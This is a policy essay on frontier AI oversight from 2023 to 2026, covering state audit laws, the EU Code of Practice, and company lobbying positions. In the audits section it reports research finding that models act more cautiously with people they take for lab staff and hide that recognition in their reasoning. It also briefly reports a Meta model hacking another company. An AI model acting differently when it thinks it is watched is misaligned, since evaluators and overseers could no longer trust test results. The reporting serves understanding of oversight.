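Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The summer version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in early September. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the same round of amendments let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them.

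Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after the audit requirement had been removed, so its endorsement is not evidence that it would have backed a version with audits. The committee listed no other frontier developer among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. Two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

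OpenAI took no public position on SB 53. In August it had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September.

The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a company must describe its own policy but does not have to undergo an audit. In most cases, companies have 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

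New York also dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state initially passed a requirement similar to the one Illinois later adopted, but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and, as in California, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed a law that no longer required audits.

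In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had focused on transparency in this period. He wrote that the dangers had still been unclear, so detailed rules risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the most serious threats, whereas disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws. By the time he published the essay, he thought the risks had become clear enough for mandatory third-party testing.

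### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) resembles the California and New York laws but adds an audit requirement that they lack. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). From January 1, 2028, any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

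The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

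The Illinois audit is narrower than the one in SB 1047. California's auditor would have had to judge whether a company had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company has published a safety framework and followed it. Illinois officials may also see less of the audit report. In the text the Senate passed, they receive a redacted version even if they ask for access, whereas SB 1047 would have entitled California's attorney general to the full report. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

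The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate by 52 votes to 5, according to WAND's *AI regulation*. Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with state governments, praised its "enforceable accountability" and hoped that other states and the federal government would build on it. OpenAI also praised the bill, but its spokesperson cited transparency, incident reporting and accountability in general, without singling out the audits.

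The trade groups CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Google and Meta have belonged to both CCIA and NetChoice, but NetChoice said its views did not necessarily represent those of its members. The groups' opposition does not show either company's position on the bill.

### External evaluation under the EU Code

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A company can sign the Code to show how it will comply, or choose another method and justify it to the European Commission.

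The Code's safety and security chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test these models in addition to the company's own staff. The evaluators must know how to test AI models and have expertise in the risk in question, such as biological weapons. The company gives any reports from the evaluators to the EU's AI Office with its own account of the model's risks. It should also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release to look for dangers earlier tests missed.

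A company can release a model without external testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. The second is when the company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

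The first exception makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste the time of scarce experts. But the company makes the initial comparison itself, so the duty will have little effect unless the AI Office checks those comparisons. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also gives companies less reason to help end the shortage.

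The Code calls for model evaluations but does not require a yearly outside audit of the whole company. Yet its duties have stronger legal backing than Illinois's, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin in August 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

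### Why require an audit?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on themselves. Voluntary audits do not fully solve this, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Anthropic made a similar point in March 2024, arguing that outside testing would eventually have to apply to every developer of frontier systems.

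Audits can also show whether companies keep their promises. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic observed that many companies had detailed safety plans, but that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed them, and that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests.

A cheaper remedy than audits is to punish false statements and protect employees who expose them. Anthropic proposed this in July 2024, and SB 53 does it. This can work when an employee knows about a violation and is willing to report it. But employees may not notice that the company has skipped a test, and a prosecutor who receives no report has little reason to investigate. An auditor looks for such failures every year, whether or not anyone complains.

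An audit can establish more when a company's commitments are specific. If a company commits to having outside experts test each new model for biological risks for at least 20 working days before release, an auditor can check whether it did so by comparing contracts, access records and release dates. If the company instead writes that it "may seek external input where appropriate", almost anything it does will comply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that several laboratories make such vague commitments, and wanted states to set substantive standards for safety frameworks.

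### Objections to the timing

The trade groups' main argument against SB 315 was that the means to carry out audits did not exist. CCIA (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill, arguing that there were no recognized certification standards for auditors and no established body to oversee them. It wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which had ordered a study of whether independent verification was feasible. NetChoice complained in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million.

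The NYU center replied that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage people to develop the expertise. It also noted that the audit checks a company against its own framework, so nobody has to agree first on how safe a model should be. This answers much of the complaint about standards, but not all of it, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Anthropic had called for practice runs two and a half years earlier, which suggests that waiting does not produce standards by itself.

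Auditors are in short supply. Latham & Watkins warned that traditional financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A legal requirement for audits would create demand for such people, though AI companies would compete to hire many of them. Under AB 1405, a California bill, auditors would have to enroll with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Enrollment would help companies find available auditors but would not train new ones.

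In 2024, Anthropic worried that legislators might lock in the wrong rules. It told the appropriations committee that safety plans were still "wet clay" and that its own plan, less than a year old, had proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 quoted the opposite warning, that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. An audit of a company's own plan partly avoids this dilemma, because the company can improve the plan without waiting for a new law. The company can also weaken the plan, but SB 315 requires it to publish and justify any material change.

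### Objections to state laws

In its 2024 letter, OpenAI mainly objected to a state, rather than the federal government, writing the rules. If several states set different audit requirements, a company could have to prepare several reports on the same procedures, and a state agency may know little about biological weapons. Anthropic accepted that national security might be best handled at the federal level, but told Newsom it did not expect Congress to act in time.

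By May 2026, OpenAI had largely accepted this view. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, still wanted national standards but said that, without federal action, the state laws were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach", according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The change was easier because the laws had become similar. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own. Only one of the three states requires an audit, so companies did not yet face conflicting audit rules. The industry's campaigns for preemption would have removed the state laws whether or not they conflicted.

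### Objections to audits as such

Even a well-timed federal law would leave some problems unsolved. An auditor who can read a company's secrets can leak them, and a thief might target the auditor if that is easier than stealing from the company. The Chamber of Progress argued that SB 315 could force companies to share sensitive systems without clear standards, according to AI Directory. Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These limits reduce the risk of theft, but a company could also use them to hinder a thorough audit. Auditors can check most of a company's promises about how it tests a model without having a copy of the model's weights.

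Delay was another concern. NetChoice argued that money spent on compliance would not go to research, and that startups would suffer more than large companies. The revenue threshold exempts startups, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 315 requires a company to wait for an audit before releasing a model. External testing before release, which the EU Code calls for, is more likely to cause delay, though that is part of its purpose if the testers find something dangerous.

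The objection that audits may turn into box-ticking is harder to answer. CCIA warned of "process for process's sake", and NetChoice predicted "theater" because auditors would have to apply undefined terms such as "unreasonable" risk. That criticism fits SB 1047 better than SB 315, whose audit clause does not require auditors to judge whether a model's risk is unreasonable. This makes the audit easier to carry out but less informative, because a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive a clean report for a dangerous model.

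Auditors can also grow too close to the people they check. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work alongside staff and join them for drinks come to see them as friends. He also thought auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents was no more useful than giving them none. But talking to staff every day, which is a good way to learn what the documents leave out, can also create those friendships. Rotating auditors would help, as would the cooling-off period Brundage and colleagues want, but SB 315's audit clause requires neither.

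Testing the models themselves is also difficult. In August 2026 researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behavior to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when answering people they took for AI laboratory employees. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, while newer ones do not. An auditor can still confirm from a company's records that it ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to tell whether the model behaved in those tests as it would with the public.

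## The 2025 retreat from calls for international oversight

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models. Two years later, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Microsoft similarly reversed its position on licensing. But the 2025 retreat from calls for international oversight was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic had never asked for an international agency, and at Google the idea had come from the AI laboratory, not the policy staff.

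### The change in Washington and Paris

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park took place in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned there against "excessive regulation", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reported that leaders preferred to talk about speeding up AI progress, which extremely disappointed many groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit. Fifty-seven states and international bodies signed the final declaration, but the United States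 and Britain did not. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's move away from existential threats, although they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity.

Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity" and criticized its neglect of safety, but he did not ask for international inspectors. In his statement, published by Anthropic, he predicted that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest, and possibly by 2026 or 2027. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and, with third-party evaluators taking part, to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons "for developers building in their countries". His first priority, however, was for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

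The American government made its position explicit in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. His speech cannot explain the companies' new positions, which they had set out months earlier. But it meant that an American company repeating OpenAI's 2023 proposal would now contradict its own government.

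### Three submissions to the White House

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what a national "AI Action Plan" should contain. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. The March submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best documentary record of what the companies wanted from the new administration.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the natural comparison is with what they published or told the Senate in 2023:

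| | OpenAI, May 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, July 2023 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International body | An authority like the IAEA, with powers of inspection | None; a compact among allies on investment and data center security | None | None; agreements between governments to stop chip smuggling |
| Audits | By independent experts, for powerful models | Only security checks on products sold to federal agencies | Part of a compulsory regime | None |
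| Testing | Required before release | "Purely voluntary and optional" | Required during training and before release | Voluntary at first; required if evidence shows critical risks |
| Licensing | For models above a threshold | None | No license, but a ban on releasing models that fail tests | None |

The comparison is imperfect because the White House had asked how to keep America ahead in AI, so a company could still believe in an international agency and leave it out of its answer. But OpenAI explicitly said that federal testing should be voluntary.

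OpenAI's vice president for global affairs proposed that AI companies work with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and let it test models on secure federal premises (Lehane, 2025). In return, the companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security, with California's SB 1047 as the example. This protection is called preemption, because federal law would displace state law. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant it.

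If Congress had agreed to the proposal, a voluntary federal program would have replaced state rules on the security of frontier models for participating companies. The proposal did not specify whether a company that stopped cooperating would lose its exemption from state rules. In 2023, Altman had wanted a federal agency that could revoke a company's license.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) pointed out that preemption could instantly eliminate the more than 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. OpenAI cited that number when it complained of a "patchwork". But its request covered only rules on frontier model security, which a small share of those bills addressed.

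In 2025 OpenAI based much of its argument against domestic rules on competition with China. Lehane wrote that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and could therefore weaken American competitiveness. This is a real problem for any rule that covers only one of the competing countries, and an agreement that covered both would be one solution. In 2023 Altman had said that effective regulation needed "something global", but OpenAI's 2025 plans for cooperation abroad left China out. The proposed compact would unite America's allies in competition with Chinese AI, and American diplomats would encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies.

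Google's position had changed less, since its 2023 filing had already opposed a "Department of AI". Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It supported preemption of state laws on frontier models and called for the Commerce Department to develop voluntary evaluations. It also said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models, whereas Amodei had requested checkpoints during training in his 2023 proposals.

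Google did propose an international arrangement, which it called "home government" testing. A developer whose models had abilities relevant to national security would work with its own government on narrow tests, and other countries would accept the results. For example, CAISI might test whether a new Gemini model could help with biological weapons, and Britain would let Google sell the model without testing it again. This would spare companies duplicate tests and suit countries with no testers of their own. But Britain would have to trust the American tests, and Google wanted those to be voluntary. Google did not propose an international body to check the national testers, like ICAO, which checks aviation regulators.

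Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements the institute had signed with companies in 2024, but did not ask for preemption. It said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about such weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed they existed, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence.

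This was weaker than Amodei's 2023 request. Anthropic was stricter about chips, and wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreements were meant to keep chips away from China, though they could also help a future inspectorate by showing where the chips were.

### Altman returns to the Senate

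Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, with Microsoft's Brad Smith and the heads of two AI hardware suppliers. The hearing was about winning the AI race. In *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, Goldman (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) asked for more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers, but did not mention an oversight agency, audits or licenses. He also said OpenAI was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had said that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI. By his own account that approach had now begun, so he could not defend dropping his call for licensing by saying it was still too early.

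In the best-known exchange, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America copied Europe and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He then talked mostly about access to training data and the need to build infrastructure and get the world to use American products. He also said he was "nervous about standards being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

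Tech Policy Press overstated Altman's position when it reported that he had called proposals for developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous." Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can vet its own system without it. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary independent evaluations, Altman called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Cruz's question also invited a negative answer, since few witnesses would defend a process described as heavy-handed. But Altman did not describe a lighter kind of approval that he could accept, although he had proposed one two years before.

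Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", but added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. When asked whether the country needed NIST to support the development of standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", while the other three witnesses said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

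Smith's answer to Cruz received less attention than Altman's, but it was nearly as large a change. He agreed with Altman and warned that "preapproval requirements including at state levels" would slow innovation. But he kept part of his 2023 licensing plan. At the end of the 2025 hearing, he said the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", which do not necessarily let the reviewer block a release.

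Senators' positions had also changed. Senator Blumenthal had wanted a new agency in 2023, but in 2025 Senator Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anybody, even on his side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval.

One of Altman's answers suggested closer ties with the government. He said that OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights only to the National Laboratories, the Energy Department's research centers. Companies had earlier refused to give their weights to British testers. The arrangement shows that OpenAI would trust a government body with its most valuable property, but the laboratories were using the models for scientific research, so it does not show that OpenAI wanted them to supervise it.

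### Preemption and political money

At the same hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for states or some other form of preemption. Altman was not sure what a learning period meant, but said a single, light federal approach "sounds great". He had said earlier that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult.

Two weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In June, Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Late in the year, supporters tried again to pass one through the annual defense bill, but failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force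 to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not override those laws by itself, for the reason given in OpenAI's footnote.

The campaign also moved into elections. In August 2025, a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started with more than $100 million in commitments, about ten times the size of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political committees.

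The political committee Leading the Future wanted a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Opposing him could also warn other legislators that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a bill.

Brockman gave the money personally, so the committee's positions were not formally OpenAI's. But he had signed the company's 2023 post calling for an authority like the IAEA. Supporting an international agency for superintelligence is consistent with wanting a single set of rules in America. It is harder to reconcile with a campaign against the sponsor of a law that mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, because OpenAI had said national rules should come before the agency.

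In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

### What the companies still asked for

Anthropic was a partial exception to the retreat in 2025. It endorsed California's transparency law, SB 53. When the White House published its Action Plan in July, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but said that transparency standards for AI development and strict export controls were still crucial next steps. The company now asked mainly for disclosure, which was less than it had asked for in 2023. But it still asked for a binding rule when the administration and most of its competitors were arguing for fewer binding rules.

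Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was still recommending a joint research project for AGI modeled on CERN, a watchdog like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, and a wider body in which many countries would decide how to use the technology. A few weeks later, Google's policy staff filed a submission that contained none of these proposals. The company had been similarly divided in 2023. Hassabis's remarks expressed his own beliefs but did not commit Google to lobby for them.

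In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on November 6, 2025, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. It recommended that the leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards. For ordinary AI, it wanted few new rules and no patchwork of state laws. OpenAI did not expect normal regulation to achieve much if superintelligence came quickly. It said companies would then have to work closely with the governments of several countries and with bodies such as the safety institutes.

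OpenAI's 2025 post is the best evidence that the company had not given up on international cooperation. In it, OpenAI raised the possibility that the whole field might need to slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. But the post was much less specific than the 2023 one, which had listed the powers of an international authority. OpenAI now said that governments would coordinate with companies, but not who could overrule a company that disagreed.

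### Changed beliefs, politics or interests

Altman told Schatz that he had changed his position because he had learned more about the harm regulation could do. He told another senator that a long process in Europe had forced OpenAI to withhold new products there for months. Experience like this can honestly change someone's mind, but he did not say what he had learned that made his 2023 proposal a bad one. That proposal would have exempted most of the products Europeans were waiting for. He also remained impressed by the technology, since he now expected AGI within four years.

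If the companies retreated because their beliefs changed, their positions in 2026 should follow the evidence. New signs of danger should lead them to call for strict oversight again, even if the White House dislikes it. If Altman really concluded that prior approval does more harm than good, he should keep opposing it even after politicians come to favor it.

A simpler explanation is political. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi's main guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood. The timing supports this. In August 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it still argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. By March 2025, after the election, it wanted the federal role to be voluntary. Lehane told Fox Business that the new administration had been "incredibly accessible", and a company might reasonably not want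 to lose that access by lobbying for something the president opposed. If this explanation is right, the companies would be expected to support oversight in 2026 only when the administration does, and in roughly the form it prefers.

The change of US administration does not fully explain the retreat. OpenAI had already lobbied to lighten the EU's AI Act in 2022 and opposed California's SB 1047 before the 2024 election, and Anthropic asked for more oversight under the same administration.

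The companies' own interests could explain those earlier episodes. The AI Act and the state bills of 2024 and 2025, unlike the international authority OpenAI supported in 2023, would soon have applied to its own models. The company also had more to lose from delay. In January 2025 Altman had joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that would need fast permits and huge amounts of electricity. Smith told the Senate that the race with China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and Microsoft sells such technology. If interests explain the retreat, companies in 2026 are likely to support rules that they already meet or that replace stricter ones, and to resist any that could hold back a product.

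The explanations can all be partly true, and some events of 2026 fit more than one. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law is hard to explain by White House politics, because the administration was trying to stop state regulation. It is easier to explain by the company's interests, since the audits cannot delay a release. Google's shift is also easier to explain by its interests. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published by Google, suggests a body that could verify companies' security practices and incident plans before they release frontier models. This is close to the kind of checkpoint Google resisted in 2025, but the body would examine a company's preparations and would not have to decide whether the model itself was safe.

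In September 2026 Altman said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models reached "a quite significant level of capability", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). By then the administration was reviewing new models, including OpenAI's Astra, under a process that Altman described as voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." His statement therefore fits the political explanation as well as it fits the explanation that he was responding to evidence. A company's support for oversight is better evidence of its beliefs when the government has not asked for that support and the company stands to lose by giving it.

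## Meta and xAI, 2023 to 2026

Meta never asked for an international inspectorate or a licensing agency, so it had fewer positions to reverse in 2025 than OpenAI or Microsoft. Since 2023, Meta has argued that publishing a model's weights makes the model safer because anyone can then examine it. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, called for outside oversight before he announced the company and has repeated his support for oversight several times since. But xAI published its own safety rules months late.

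### Meta's case against the nuclear comparison

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model free for research and commercial use. Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, compared the release to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Meta's Nick Clegg called the comparison "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). He said the warnings about human extinction concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid". Meta had 350 people stress-testing its models over several months.

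Clegg recognized that his argument depended on the models of 2023 being weak. In a *Financial Times* article, he called openness "the best antidote" to fears about AI but conceded that more advanced models "may necessitate a different response", according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. He did not say what that response would be.

*AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous" because AI makes people smarter, whereas nuclear weapons are designed to destroy cities. This is a weak reply to OpenAI's proposal for a body like the IAEA. IAEA inspectors spend much of their time at civil nuclear plants, which also have a peaceful purpose, because a state could divert material from them to make weapons.

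Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) gives a better reason to doubt the comparison: nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can find, while AI is difficult or impossible to contain. Publishing weights makes containment even harder. OpenAI wanted an authority that could restrict how widely a developer deploys a system, but no authority can do that once people have downloaded the weights.

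LeCun accepted rules for AI products but not for research. He said in October 2023 that regulating research and development would be "incredibly counterproductive" (PYMNTS, *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*). A month earlier, he had asked governments, "especially democracies", to set common AI standards and to keep rules on transparency and red-teaming consistent around the world (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). This was the closest Meta came in 2023 to requesting international oversight, but he did not propose a body to check whether anyone followed the standards.

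He also told the senators that not every model should be open. Meta withheld a speech-generation model because it thought the potential for misuse was too great, according to City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept*.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest case for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinize them. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. In a passage that Fortune (2025) quoted, he argued that openness would stop a few companies from monopolizing the technology.

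The argument is strong on testing. People who have the weights can run any test as often as they like, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it to find abilities that its safeguards hide. They don't need a contract, and the company cannot watch the tests or remove findings. British government testers had to negotiate for some of that privacy. The two institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 had to work with an early version, whereas anyone who downloads Llama gets the same model as everyone else.

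But the weights do not show what data the company trained the model on, what its own tests found, why it decided to release the model, or what other models it has not released. Open weights can therefore replace an evaluation of the model but not an audit of the company. "Open source" is also a loose description of Meta's models. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* noted that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, had rejected the label for Llama 2 because Meta restricts how people can use the model.

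The main objection is that this inspection starts on the day of release, when it is too late to reverse the decision to release the model. If outsiders find that a closed model can help make a pathogen, its developer can add safeguards or switch the model off, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. In November 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, mocked the idea that openness brings safety: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reports that LeCun again replied that AI was not designed to wipe out cities. His reply does not address the problem that released copies cannot be recalled.

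The objection is more serious for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same open model as attackers to find and fix flaws, and Zuckerberg later said the AI company Hugging Face had done this during a security incident. Defenders are at more of a disadvantage in biology because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software.

### Meta's framework and its refusal in Brussels

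In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which it had promised at the Seoul summit. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone cause one of the catastrophes Meta describes, Meta will not release it until it has reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe and Meta cannot prevent this, Meta will stop developing the model.

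These were real limits for a company that gave its models away, but Meta writes the scenarios, runs the assessment and makes the decision. The word "uniquely" also makes the highest threshold hard to reach, since a model no more dangerous than one already available would probably not meet it.

That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A spokesperson said the company expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models", according to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*. Meta's argument about public scrutiny did not apply to the closed models, so the company now needed another form of oversight for them.

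On July 18, 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's new Code of Practice, which calls for independent outside evaluation. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). He also said the Code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on it. Kroet does not quote him naming any particular measure.

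The AI Act still applied to Meta after it refused to sign the Code, and Kroet explained that companies that did not sign could expect more inspections. Meta therefore gave up some legal certainty to avoid committing to the Code's methods. Some of those methods are harder for developers of open models to follow, because they cannot see how people use downloaded copies. Kaplan did not give this as a reason for refusing.

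Meta also began spending to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. It started a political committee for California in August 2025 and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, the next month. These committees spend the company's money, whereas Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were personal, so the committees are better evidence of what the company wants.

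### Zuckerberg's proposals of 2026

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argued that safety depends on a balance of power among many people with their own AI systems. He thought the most dangerous scenario was leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay's date.

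Meta launched new open-weight models on the same day as the essay (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). But Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" models openly. He also defended the right to train models on other models' outputs. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, to which Meta belongs, had warned Congress about this practice.

Zuckerberg proposed that frontier developers give the US government intermediate checkpoints of new models, meaning copies saved before training is complete, and provide engineers to help it find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. He also proposed that Meta's board of directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, and he encouraged other companies to do the same.

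The first proposal would let officials see a model during training, and in that respect it goes further than anything the companies promised governments between 2023 and 2025. It also implies that the objection to open release is partly right, since giving a model to everyone at once does not protect defenders well enough if they need it first. However, Zuckerberg did not want this early access to hold models back, and he wrote that any policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead.

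When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Zuckerberg (2026) replied on X that every lab already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking competitors to do the same. He added that Meta used independent evaluators in several areas and that "Other labs can just do this too."

Zuckerberg's reasoning works best for faults that customers notice. People will abandon an agent that ignores their instructions, but they may keep using one that harms strangers. His answer to such harm was legal liability. A company can compensate the victims of a hack, but an engineered pandemic could cause more damage than the company could pay for with everything it owns.

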